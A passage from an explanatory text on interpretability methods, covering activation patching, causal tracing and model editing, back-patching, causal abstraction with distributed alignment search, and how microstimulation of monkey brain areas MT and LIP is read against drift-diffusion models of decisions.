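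Restoring a state can also hide the steps that produced it. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, an imaginary network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's clean output brings back "Prize" even though the corrupted run never combined the two words, because that output already includes the attention head's contribution. Restoring the head's output alone fails, because the neuron also depends on "Peace". So a large effect from restoring a state shows that the necessary information has reached that state, but the computation that produced the information may have happened earlier.

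When the corrupted prompt has its own answer, patching a state from it into the clean run can test whether the output shifts toward that answer, as well as whether performance gets worse. A state from the Colosseum prompt should make "Rome" in particular more likely, just as the current in MT made monkeys report a particular direction. Researchers can compare such changes with the predictions of a stated algorithm, but they don't need an algorithm to use patching.

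### How the corruption and the readout change the result

An experimenter can corrupt a prompt by replacing a word or by adding random noise to the vectors of its key tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the language model GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Earlier work had identified the attention heads responsible, including name movers, which attend to a name and copy it to the output.

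In the ordinary sentence, an average of 58 per cent of the name movers' attention went to "Mary". When the researchers changed the second "John" to "Mary", making "John" the right answer, the heads' attention followed the same pattern with the names swapped. When they instead added noise to the second "John", 26 per cent of the heads' attention went to "Mary" and 21 per cent to "John".

Other heads normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Restoring the clean signals from these heads fully repaired the answer after a word replacement (an effect of 1.04), but only about half repaired it after noise (0.49). Noise therefore seems to do more than remove the information about which name is repeated. Zhang and Nanda suspect that it puts the network into an off-distribution state, one it never enters on ordinary inputs. They recommend replacing words where possible.

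The result also depends on which word the experimenter replaces. Changing the second "John" revealed only one of the three name movers. When the researchers corrupted the two names at the start of the sentence instead, almost every version of the method found all three. Changing the second "John" leaves the same two names in the sentence but alters which one is the answer, while corrupting the first two names alters what the name movers copy.

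The result can also depend on whether the experimenter measures logits or probabilities, because the two do not rise in proportion. If only two answers are possible, raising the logit difference from −1 to 1 increases the probability of the right answer from 27 to 73 per cent, but raising it from 4 to 6 increases the probability only from 98.2 to 99.8 per cent. Two components that add the same amount to the logit difference can therefore appear to have very different effects when the experimenter measures probability.

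Measuring probability can also miss components that make the right answer less likely. GPT-2 small has two such heads in the task with names, and Zhang and Nanda missed one of them when they replaced a word and measured probability. The original right answer had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could reduce it by more than 0.03. The missed head reduced it by 0.022, but a head had to reduce it by about 0.027 to count as detected. They detected both heads when they measured logit difference instead.

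Logit difference can also mislead, because it rises if a patch lowers the score of the wrong answer without raising the score of the right one. The corrupted network usually gives the wrong answer a much higher score, so a patch that simply disrupts the network can produce what looks like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers' scores separately.

### From gender bias to stored facts

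Patching grew partly out of causal mediation analysis, a method for finding how a cause produces its effect. For example, a drug might act on a disease directly but also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which also affects the disease. Aspirin is then a mediator of the drug's effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treated the neurons and attention heads of language models as mediators between a prompt and a prediction.

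They studied gender bias with prompts such as "The nurse said that". In one example, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The total effect of the change is the proportional increase in the ratio, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

To measure how much of this passes through one neuron, the researchers kept the word "nurse" but set the neuron to the value it takes for "man". The resulting change is the neuron's indirect effect. To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the neuron at its value for "nurse". Much of the bias passed through a small share of the components, some of which amplified one another. The direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, which is surprising because the effects of a transformer's components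 do not generally add together.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used the same reasoning to locate facts in a language model in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their method, causal tracing, adds noise to the subject of a sentence and then restores single internal states from a run without noise. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", they would add noise to the tokens of "Space Needle" and see which restored states made "Seattle" likely again. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's ordinary token vectors.

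"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested 1,000 factual statements on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered an average of 8.7 points, or about 47% of the average drop. States in the late layers at the last token of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the network's output is computed from them.

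A clean state at layer 15 includes the results of all earlier processing, so Meng and colleagues also measured the contributions of MLPs and attention separately. At the last token of the subject, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They then restored a clean state while keeping the MLP outputs at that token fixed to their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, but states in higher layers kept most of theirs. This suggests that the middle MLPs perform a necessary step in processing the information from lower layers. Freezing the attention outputs produced no similar difference.

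The researchers concluded that the middle MLPs recall facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. The evidence that recall happens in a narrow set of layers is weaker than these numbers make it seem. Zhang and Nanda repeated the test on 145 pairs of factual prompts. The peak in the middle layers was two to five times higher when they added noise than when they replaced words, and it hardly stood out with word replacement. They caution that this difference does not show the result with noise to be false, and word replacement produced the sharper peak in some arithmetic tasks.

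Some of the sharpness also came from restoring several neighbouring MLP layers together, as Meng and colleagues did. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer separately and summing the effects. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured the effect in probability, as in the original experiment, restoring five layers together gave a peak 1.75 times as high as the sum. The layers may do something jointly that none does alone, or restoring them together may keep corrupted information from entering between them. In either case, the peak shows the effect of the whole group rather than of its central layer.

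### Where tracing points and where editing works

Meng and colleagues tested their conclusion by changing the model's weights. Their editing method, ROME, alters one MLP so that the model gives a new answer, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. ROME worked well on the middle layers, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there. But if a fact's location determines where to edit it, tracing should predict the best layer to edit for each fact.

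Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this for 652 facts that the model GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they traced a layer's effect and then used ROME to insert a false answer at that layer. They scored the edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved. If p is the probability before the edit and p′ the probability afterwards, the score is

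(p′ − p) / (1 − p)

In GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME normally edits, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success across all facts and layers. Adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

One reason for caution is that ROME almost always worked, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. The average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other tested layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5 per cent of the variation, which left more to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the task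 was to make the model answer a noisy prompt correctly, which closely resembles causal tracing itself. Even then, always choosing an early or middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

The finding undermines the use of editing to confirm where a fact is stored. If an edit at layer 6 succeeds even when tracing points to layer 18, its success is not evidence that layer 6 held the fact. The finding also means tracing a fact does not help an engineer decide which layer to edit.

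Hase and colleagues say their results do not refute the possibility that the traced states carry the fact while the model recalls it. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, because each layer adds to a running total and a large enough change at any layer can alter it. The evidence supports Meng's choice of token better than the choice of layer, because ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject than at other tokens. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact. That would explain why edits work in many places, but it would also mean that a successful edit shows only where the model can store a fact, not where the model had stored it before the edit.

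### When information arrives too late

In a forward pass, one run of the network from input to output, the layers operate in a fixed order, and the computer's speed does not change the answer. A token can receive information at an earlier or later layer. If the information arrives too late, the layers that would have used it may already have run.

In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) found evidence of this in questions about ambiguous words. In a typical prompt, the speaker is holding a fishing rod and sees a bank, and the model must say whether the bank is a geographical feature. They mixed in unrelated sentences to make the task harder. The model must use the fishing rod to interpret "bank" before information from that word moves to the question's tokens. They stopped all other tokens from attending to the fishing-rod sentence, five layers at a time. Blocking this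 attention in early layers made the model Gemma 2 less accurate, but blocking it in the second half of the network had almost no effect.

Blocking the earliest layers from accessing the sentence works rather like a delay, because later layers can still access it. But the model did worse, which suggests that it cannot make full use of information that arrives late. Blocking attention to the unrelated sentences in early layers improved accuracy.

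In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied a similar problem in two-step questions. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model must first identify John Lennon and then recall Yoko Ono. They collected cases in which a model could answer each step separately but failed at the combined question. They suspected that the model was identifying Lennon too late, when the remaining layers no longer contained the information about his spouse.

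Researchers looked for the intermediate answer by copying internal states into another prompt that leads the model to describe what each state represents. In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the intermediate answer first became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. It also appeared later on failed questions in three of the other five models, but slightly earlier in the remaining two, so a late intermediate answer cannot explain every failure.

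### Sending a state back to an earlier layer

To test their explanation, Biran and colleagues introduced back-patching. They saved a state from a later layer, ran the same prompt again and inserted the state at the same token in an earlier layer. The layers in between could then process it a second time. This produced the right answer to 32 to 66 per cent of the questions the model had failed, depending on the model and the token.

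These figures are the share of questions for which at least one pair of layers worked. A 32-layer network has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and Biran and colleagues identified the successful pairs by checking the answers afterwards. They acknowledge that back-patching is not a practical way to answer questions unless someone can choose the layers in advance. With so many attempts, some successes may also come from disturbances that happen to favour the right answer.

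One check is to send back a state that should not help. *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026) reports this control, using a state from another prompt with a different answer. The researchers tried 78 pairs of layers on 210 questions and retested the two best. In the first run, moving the right state from layer 16 to layer 13 succeeded on 36.7 per cent of questions, but moving the wrong state succeeded on 29.0 per cent. Much of the apparent success therefore did not depend on information in the state about that question.

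The best pair of layers also changed between runs. In a second run, on 420 questions, moving a state from layer 19 to layer 10 beat its control by 8.8 percentage points, and moving it from layer 16 to layer 13 did so by 2.8. In a third run, on 420 new questions, moving a state from layer 16 to layer 13 beat its control by 8.6 points, but moving it from layer 19 to layer 10 did slightly worse than its control. A question's own state does seem to help sometimes, but the effects are too small and unstable to show where the network carries out the second step.

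Even a reliable improvement would have two possible explanations. If a network has L layers and the experimenter moves a state from layer s back to layer t, the information passes through

L + (s − t)

layers altogether. In a 32-layer network, moving a state from layer 20 to layer 10 gives it 42 layers of processing. The model might succeed because the early layers contain a fact that the later ones lack, as Biran and colleagues propose, or because it needed more steps of computation. Back-patching changes both at once. A delay in one eye's signal is simpler in this respect, because the signal still passes through the same neurons.

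More processing can reduce accuracy. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) describes experiments on models that answer questions about pictures. After finding the layers for which back-patching worked best, the researchers repeated the procedure up to ten times. In all but one combination of model and task, accuracy fell after the first round and kept falling. The researchers attribute this to increasingly off-distribution states. An early layer learned during training to work with the output of the layer before it, and a state resembles that output less and less as it passes repeatedly through the middle of the network.

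### Removing a visual cue partway through

Researchers can also keep a signal at its own layer and test how late they can remove it. Wang and Lu (2026) did this in *Inference Dynamics* with image classifiers that use misleading cues. In one set of pictures, water birds usually appear in front of water, so a classifier may rely on the background to identify the bird.

They made a second version of each picture without the cue and ran the classifier on both. At a chosen layer of the original run, they then replaced only the states at the cue's location with the corresponding states from the run without it. This is activation patching, with the replacement limited to one part of the image. Their measure is the share of the cue's effect that the replacement removes:

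W = (original − replaced) / (original − cue-free)

Each term is the logit for the class the network chose for the original picture. Suppose this logit is 6 with the cue and 2 without it. If replacing the states at an early layer lowers the logit to 2.4, W is (6 − 2.4) / (6 − 2), or 0.9, and the replacement has removed nearly all of the cue's influence. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers the logit only to 5.6, W is 0.1.

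Wang and Lu also measured how much of the difference between the two runs remained at the cue's location. In 80 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the pictures and the network, the difference began to spread to other locations before W fell. For a while, replacing the states at the cue's original location still removed most of its effect, even though the cue had left traces elsewhere. W later dropped and stayed low in 86 to 93 per cent of cases, with the median drop occurring between 57 and 66 per cent of the way through the network.

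Wang and Lu call this point evidence lock-in, but they do not claim that the cue's influence has become irreversible. Replacing the states at other locations as well might still remove it. Some loss of control is also expected because the test replaces states only at the cue's location. One of the networks was a vision transformer, which commonly reads its answer from a separate summary token that has no location in the picture. Once that token holds the information needed for the answer, replacing the states at the cue's location cannot change it.

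The timing still predicted where a correction would work. In 83 to 91 per cent of cases, the best layer for removing the cue came before lock-in. The researchers also measured accuracy on the group of pictures that the classifier got wrong most often, such as those where the background suggests the wrong bird. The best correction before lock-in left this accuracy 6.1 to 8.6 percentage points higher than the best correction after it.

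## How does an intervention test a hypothesis about the algorithm?

Suppose a neural network takes three numbers and always returns their sum. It might add the first two numbers and then the third, or start with the last two, and its answers would be the same either way. Activation patching can show which internal states affect the answers, but to find out what steps the network follows, a researcher also needs a hypothesis that predicts the exact output after each patch.

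In an example from the Stanford AI Lab, a network adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two to get an intermediate sum, S, keeps the third separate, and then adds the third to S. The network has three internal states, L1, L2 and L3, and the researcher suspects that L3 carries S. For the input [1, 3, 5], S is 4 and the output is 9. For [4, 5, 6], S is 9 and the output is 15.

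The researcher runs the network on [4, 5, 6] and saves L3, then runs it on [1, 3, 5] with the saved L3 in place of the usual one. If the hypothesis is right, the network now adds 9 and 5 and returns 14. Neither input sums to 14, so the patch can't have just copied the answer from the other run.

Other outputs would suggest that L3 carries something else:

| Output | What L3 seems to carry |
|---|---|
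| 9 | Nothing that changes the answer on its own |
| 10 | The third number |
| 11 | The second number |
| 12 | The first number, or the second and third together |
| 13 | The first and third numbers |
| 14 | The first and second numbers |
| 15 | All three numbers |

An output of 12 is ambiguous because replacing 1 with 4 adds 3 to the total, and so does replacing 3 and 5 with 5 and 6. Using [4, 5, 9] as the second input would remove the ambiguity, because the output would be 12 if L3 carried only the first number and 15 if it carried the other two. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs.

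L3 might carry the sum, 9, or it might carry 4 and 5 separately and leave a later step to add them. Replacing L3 would have the same effect in both cases, for this pair (where the predicted answer is 14) and for any other, so testing more pairs would not tell them apart. To do that, the researcher would have to look for a part of L3 that carries the first number alone.

### When the high-level model matches the network

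The test compares the network with a high-level model, a small causal model of the algorithm the network is hypothesized to run. In this example, the model's variables are the three inputs, S, and the output. An alignment specifies which network states correspond to each variable and how to translate those states into values of the variable.

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the base input but gives one variable the value it takes on the source input. They replace S in the high-level model and the state aligned with S in the network. The high-level model is simple enough that the researcher knows its answer in advance.

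The theory of causal abstraction states when the high-level model is a correct summary of the network. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same outcome as translating first and then intervening on the high-level model:

τ(N(x, i)) = H(τ(x), τ(i))

Here N(x, i) is the full state of the network when it runs on input x under intervention i, H is the same for the high-level model, and τ translates from the network to the high-level model. In the example, the left side is what the network returns after the patch, and the right side is 9 + 5 = 14. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general theory and links it to Marr's algorithmic level.

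An exact match requires the equation to hold for every input and every intervention that the alignment covers. Trained networks rarely meet this standard, and nobody could test every case in a large one. Researchers instead report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the answer that the high-level model predicts. A network can answer every question correctly without interventions and still score poorly, because it may reach its answers by different steps from those in the high-level model.

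### Variables spread over several neurons

A low score can also mean that the researcher looked for the variable in the wrong place. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that takes two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1, and answers "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons have the values

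h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and the network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. When p and q are both 1, the total is 1.88. For any other input it is at most 1.28.

One hypothesis is that h₁ carries p and h₂ carries q. We can test it with p = 0, q = 1 as the base and p = 1, q = 1 as the source. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the base value of h₁ with its source value should change the answer to "true". The source value of h₁ is 0.60 and h₂ stays at its base value of 0.94. The total is 1.54 and the network still outputs "false", so the alignment is wrong.

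The hypothesis still scores 94 per cent, because replacing h₁ gives the predicted answer in 15 of the 16 combinations of base and source. The predicted answer is "false" in 12 of the 16, so a network that always answered "false" would score 75 per cent. An accuracy score therefore means little unless we know how high a wrong hypothesis could score on the same pairs.

The network does carry p and q, but each is spread over both neurons. If we plot h₁ and h₂ as the coordinates of a point, the network has rotated the point (p, q) by 20 degrees. Rotating it back gives p and q separately. If the researcher then replaces the first coordinate and reapplies the 20-degree rotation, the total becomes 1.88 and the network answers "true". All 16 combinations now match.

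Larger networks often spread variables over neurons in this way. Each layer takes weighted sums of the activations before it, so it can read a variable from a combination of neurons as easily as from one. A single neuron can also contribute to several variables, as both neurons do here, so replacing a whole neuron can alter more than one of them at once.

Geiger and Wu's group introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find the right rotation automatically:

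1. Choose a variable in the high-level model, a location in the network and the number of directions, k, that the variable may occupy there.
2. For many pairs of inputs, use the high-level model to work out the answer that the network should give after the interchange.
3. Rotate the activation vectors from both inputs, copy k coordinates from the source to the base, undo the rotation and let the network finish its run.
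4. Adjust the rotation in small steps that bring the network's answers closer to the predicted ones, leaving the network's own weights unchanged.
5. Measure the accuracy on new pairs that the search did not use.

In symbols, the patched vector is

h = h_base + R(Rᵀh_source − Rᵀh_base)

where the columns of R are the k directions and Rᵀh gives the position of h along them. Everything at right angles to those directions keeps its base value. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that DAS leaves room there for activity that has no effect on the task. Researchers originally had to choose k by trial and error, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version, Boundless DAS, that learns it during the search.

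### When a perfect score has two explanations

Geiger and Wu's group tested DAS on a network that had learned the same–different puzzle that psychologists give to children. The high-level model had two intermediate results, which recorded whether each of two pairs matched. In the network's first layer, DAS found directions for both results with 100 per cent accuracy, while a search through groups of neighbouring neurons reached only 60 per cent. When DAS was used to test the hypothesis that the network stored the identity of the first item, its accuracy was about 50 per cent, close to chance.

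These figures come from the pairs that DAS used to learn the rotation, so they are a weaker test than results on new pairs would be. But under the same conditions, DAS could not fit the rival hypothesis.

A second network judged whether one sentence followed from another. The sentences differed by one word, as in "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and "A man is talking to someone in a car". The high-level model had one variable for whether the word in the first sentence entails its replacement (a taxi is a car) and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. DAS again reached 100 per cent.

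The researchers then searched within the directions that seemed to carry the entailment relation. These directions split into smaller parts that carried the identities of the two words, with an accuracy of 97 to 98 per cent. The state that seemed to represent "the first word entails the second" contained the two words themselves, from which later layers could compute the relation. This is the same ambiguity as between the sum 9 and the separate numbers 4 and 5. In the same–different network, a similar search for the identity of the first item did no better than chance, which suggests that the network had already compared the items by that point.

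### Which methods find causal variables?

*MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods for finding variables on the same models and tasks. One of its high-level models adds two-digit numbers column by column and carries a 1 when the units reach 10. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, only the base needs a carried 1. If the intervention removes the carried digit and changes nothing else, the network should answer 32 instead of 42.

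Another task uses multiple-choice questions. The hypothesis is that a language model first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the base question labels its options A, B, C and D, and the answer is D. The source question labels its options P, Q, R and S, and the answer is Q. Replacing only the base question's position variable with the source's should produce B, the second letter in the base question. Replacing the letter variable should produce Q. If both questions used the same letters, both replacements would produce B, so the experiment could not separate the two variables.

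The benchmark compared five ways of choosing what to replace. The simplest replaced the whole activation vector. Another selected individual neurons, and a third selected the directions along which the activations vary most. The other two used DAS and sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses each activation vector as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

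DAS performed best overall, and the sparse autoencoders' features worked no better than ordinary neurons. This weakens the case that such features match the variables a model uses. However, the comparison favours DAS because it learns its directions from the high-level model's predictions, while a sparse autoencoder learns its features without information about the task.

On the multiple-choice questions, DAS separated the answer's position from its letter in many layers. Replacing the whole vector worked in some layers but did poorly on average, because it changed both variables together. In addition problems, the methods did not reliably locate the carried digit, either because they missed it or because the model adds numbers without carrying.

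The benchmark excludes examples that the model gets wrong, so its scores describe only how the model reaches correct answers. Some of its test sets are also small. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,000 examples in each test set for addition but only 50 in each for the simplest multiple-choice task, where a difference of a few points between methods could easily be luck. In the open competition it reports on, which used the benchmark, only one team entered the part on finding variables. That team improved significantly on earlier scores with methods that can bend the space of activations as well as rotate it.

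DAS is also slow, because researchers must run a separate search at each location where the variable might be. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) first narrows down the locations. It replaces each high-level variable and each candidate network state, records how the output changes, and matches variables to states with similar effects. On the benchmark's multiple-choice task, using these matches to guide DAS made it about 20 times faster, with similar accuracy. Intervening directly on the matched states, without DAS, came within 3.5 percentage points of a full search.

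### How Llama adds months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (May 2026) used these tests to distinguish between two plausible algorithms. They asked the language model Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier research had found that language models arrange their activations for the months in a circle, so Llama might find the answer by moving six steps around it. Or it might treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February.

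The researchers first used DAS to find where the model carries the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. For example, they copied only the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", which should produce December. Just before the MLP in layer 18, replacing the starting month or the number gave the predicted answer more than 95 per cent of the time. Just after it, replacing the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, while the model's answer became easy to replace. This MLP therefore seems to combine the two inputs, but both algorithms have to do that somewhere, so the result does not favour either.

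The next test patched states between month questions and ordinary sums. A state from "6+8=" made the model answer a month question with "February", and such patches worked about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly.

Patching in the other direction was more informative. The researchers copied a state from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem. If the model had added 6 and 8, the output should be 14. If the state carried only a position on a twelve-month circle, it could not distinguish 14 from 2, since both correspond to February. Across the month questions, the model gave the predicted sum more than 60 per cent of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114. It never answered with a month. Questions with the same month as their answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, also produced different numbers.

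The method also helped explain some of the model's mistakes. Llama often fails on questions such as "twenty months after October". When the researchers patched states from failed questions into addition problems, the model produced the right sum (30 in this example) in 63 per cent of cases. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

The model has the circle but does not seem to use it for the addition. A probe could find the circle at the word for the starting month. At the last token, where the addition happens, the probe could not reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25, well after the MLP in layer 18 had combined the inputs. Someone using only decoding might have inferred the wrong algorithm.

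Feucht and colleagues also traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in that MLP. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent. Setting all the other neurons in the MLP to zero instead cut it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons fall into groups that track the remainder when the sum is divided by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and together these remainders identify the sum. Column addition works differently, which may be why the benchmark's methods could not find a carried digit in Llama.

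The account is incomplete. Patches from month questions into sums did not produce the predicted number in a large minority of cases, and the researchers did not study how the model turns 14 into February. They tested one model, and only on questions that add time, so Llama may handle "four months before July" differently.

### Beyond the tested pairs

High accuracy supports a proposed algorithm only on the pairs that researchers tested. Chang and colleagues make this point about their own results, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) explains why agreement under interchange interventions is weaker than a full match between the two models. An interchange can only use values that arise on some input. If every input to the addition network is between 1 and 10, S is never above 20, so researchers cannot use an interchange to test what the network would do if S were 1,000. Very flexible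 searches can also produce high accuracy even when the network does not use the proposed variable.

An average score can also hide a consistent failure. If the addition network follows the proposed steps except when the third number is 0, it may still score 90 per cent overall. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore checks which pairs of inputs are interchangeable and looks for groups of inputs on which the high-level model always holds. This could show whether the other 10 per cent is noise or a sign of a second algorithm.

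The score also depends only on the output. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) criticizes it for not checking the high-level model's other variables or the steps that connect them. Suppose the high-level model adds four numbers one at a time. Replacing the first intermediate sum should change both the second intermediate sum and the final answer, but the score counts only the final answer. Researchers can partly address this by testing each intermediate variable separately.

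All these tests require someone to propose the algorithm first. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", because researchers choose an algorithm and then search for it in the network. The strategy works for two-digit addition, which people understand, but is much harder to apply to a network that predicts how proteins fold. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the high-level model directly from the network's activity. Their proofs assume that a few hidden factors explain how the network's many variables affect one another. They have tested the method mainly on simulated systems whose high-level model they already knew.

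If researchers have found the right variables, those variables should also help predict how a model behaves on inputs unlike the ones they studied. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* by trying to predict when a language model would answer correctly. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price fell between two limits. The model was right 96 per cent of the time when prices were in dollars, but 91 per cent when the researchers replaced the dollar sign with the lira sign.

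For each new question, the researchers took the state that was supposed to carry an intermediate result, such as whether the price was above the lower limit, and inserted it into the model's processing of several familiar questions that it had answered correctly. If the model then gave the answers that the high-level model predicted, it had probably computed the intermediate result properly for the new question, and the researchers predicted that it would answer that question correctly.

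They scored the predictions by the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer would rank above a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On the questions with the new currency sign, their method scored 0.86, and using the probability the model gave its own answer scored 0.63. Another task was to complete sentences such as "John gave a book to" with the right name. When they changed the language of the names, their method scored 0.997 and the model's probability scored 0.77. Their method performed best on eight of ten such changes across five tasks, and its average score was 13.84 per cent higher than earlier methods' average.

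This is good evidence that the located variables matter beyond the original questions. But the method requires running the model on each new question and inspecting its internal state, so it can't identify in advance which kinds of question the model will struggle with. It also needs a reasonably complete high-level model of the algorithm. On ordinary exam questions from many subjects, where the researchers knew little more than that the model had to pick one of several options, the method did slightly worse than the model's own probabilities.

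Variables with higher interchange intervention accuracy were generally better at predicting whether the model would answer correctly, but not as accuracy approached 100 per cent. Some variables in early layers had very high accuracy but predicted poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. They recommend choosing between equally accurate alignments by how well each predicts the model's successes and failures.

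## Which level of description does an intervention speak to?

When experimenters pass a current through a patch of area MT and a monkey's judgements of motion change, they learn that this tissue affects those judgements. If they can also show that the current changed one quantity in the calculation behind the judgements and left the others alone, they may learn something about the calculation itself. In Marr's terms, a claim about the tissue belongs to the implementation level, and a claim about the quantity belongs to the algorithmic level.

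A change in the answers is enough to support the claim about tissue. To support the claim about the algorithm, experimenters need a model of the calculation and a measurement that would have come out differently if the current had changed another quantity instead. Decisions about moving dots are a good test case because two different changes can bias a monkey's choices by the same amount.

### Two ways to produce the same bias

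A common model treats such a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The total moves up and down until it reaches one of two bounds. At +1 the monkey chooses right, and at −1 it chooses left. At time t the total is

x(t) = x₀ + μt + W(t)

Here x₀ is the starting point and μ is the drift, the average change per unit of time. The drift depends on how strongly the dots move in one direction. W(t) is accumulated random noise, whose variance grows by 1 per unit of time. If the dots have no overall direction and nothing else favours either side, x₀ and μ are both 0. The monkey then chooses right half the time, and a decision takes 1 unit of time on average.

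Suppose an intervention makes the monkey choose right on 73 per cent of these trials. It might have added 0.5 to the drift, as real rightward motion would. Or it might have given the total a head start, so that it begins at 0.462 instead of 0. If A is the distance from the start to the right-hand bound and B the distance to the left-hand one, the probability of choosing right is

P = (e^(2μB) − 1) / (e^(2μB) − e^(−2μA))

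or simply B / (A + B) when the drift is zero. With the extra drift, A and B are both 1 and P is 1.718 / 2.350, or 0.73. With the head start, A is 0.538 and B is 1.462, so P is 1.462 / 2, which is also 0.73.

The decision times are different:

| What the intervention changes | Choices to the right | Mean time, right | Mean time, left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Drift, from 0 to 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
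| Starting point, from 0 to 0.462 | 73% | 0.62 | 1.24 |

A head start toward one bound shortens the distance to it and lengthens the distance to the other. Extra rightward drift speeds up both choices equally. Leftward choices get faster because the drift adds more to the total the longer a decision lasts, so most of the leftward choices that remain are ones that noise produced early.

The choices alone show that the tissue affects the decision and which side stimulating it makes more likely. The decision times are also needed to tell whether the intervention changed the incoming evidence or the total.

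When the dots move in a net direction, extra drift no longer affects the two choices equally. With bounds at +1 and −1 and no head start, the mean decision time for a drift of μ is tanh(μ)/μ. If rightward motion gives a drift of 1, adding 0.5 shortens the mean decision time from 0.76 to 0.60. If leftward motion gives a drift of −1, adding 0.5 cancels half of it and lengthens the mean from 0.76 to 0.92. Extra rightward drift should therefore make correct rightward choices faster and correct leftward choices slower.

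### What the current changed in MT and LIP

Ditterich and colleagues found this pattern when they stimulated MT in monkeys that could answer whenever they were ready. At the 15 of 20 sites where the current clearly biased the choices, it sped up correct choices of the neurons' preferred direction by 39 milliseconds in one monkey and 37 in the other, and slowed correct choices of the opposite direction by 44 and 58 milliseconds.

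If the current acts like extra motion, the choices and the times should give similar estimates of how much motion it added. In one monkey, the current was equivalent to an extra 13.7 per cent of the dots moving together when estimated from the choices, and 11.6 per cent when estimated from the times. The estimates differed more in the other monkey, at 27.7 and 17.4 per cent. But across sites, the two estimates were strongly correlated, at 0.97.

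Ditterich and colleagues also conclude from the slower choices that activity in MT neurons that prefer upward motion counts against "down", so the brain accumulates the difference between the "up" and "down" groups. Suppose instead that each group supplied evidence to a separate total, and the first total to reach its bound decided the answer. Stimulating the "up" neurons would speed up their own total and leave the other unchanged. Only the quickest "down" decisions could then still finish first, so "down" choices would become faster on average, but they became slower.

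MT neurons with opposite preferences hardly inhibit each other, so some later area probably computes the difference between their activity. Ditterich and colleagues also explain why this difference would be useful to accumulate: it is proportional to the logarithm of how much more likely one direction is than the other, given the neurons' activity. This explanation is at the computational level, since it concerns what a good solution to the problem would be.

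In the related experiment on LIP, monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets. The electrode was among neurons that respond to one of these targets, and the dots were outside the part of the visual field to which these neurons respond. Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen report in *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task* that stimulation made monkeys choose the neurons' target more often and more quickly, and the other target more slowly.

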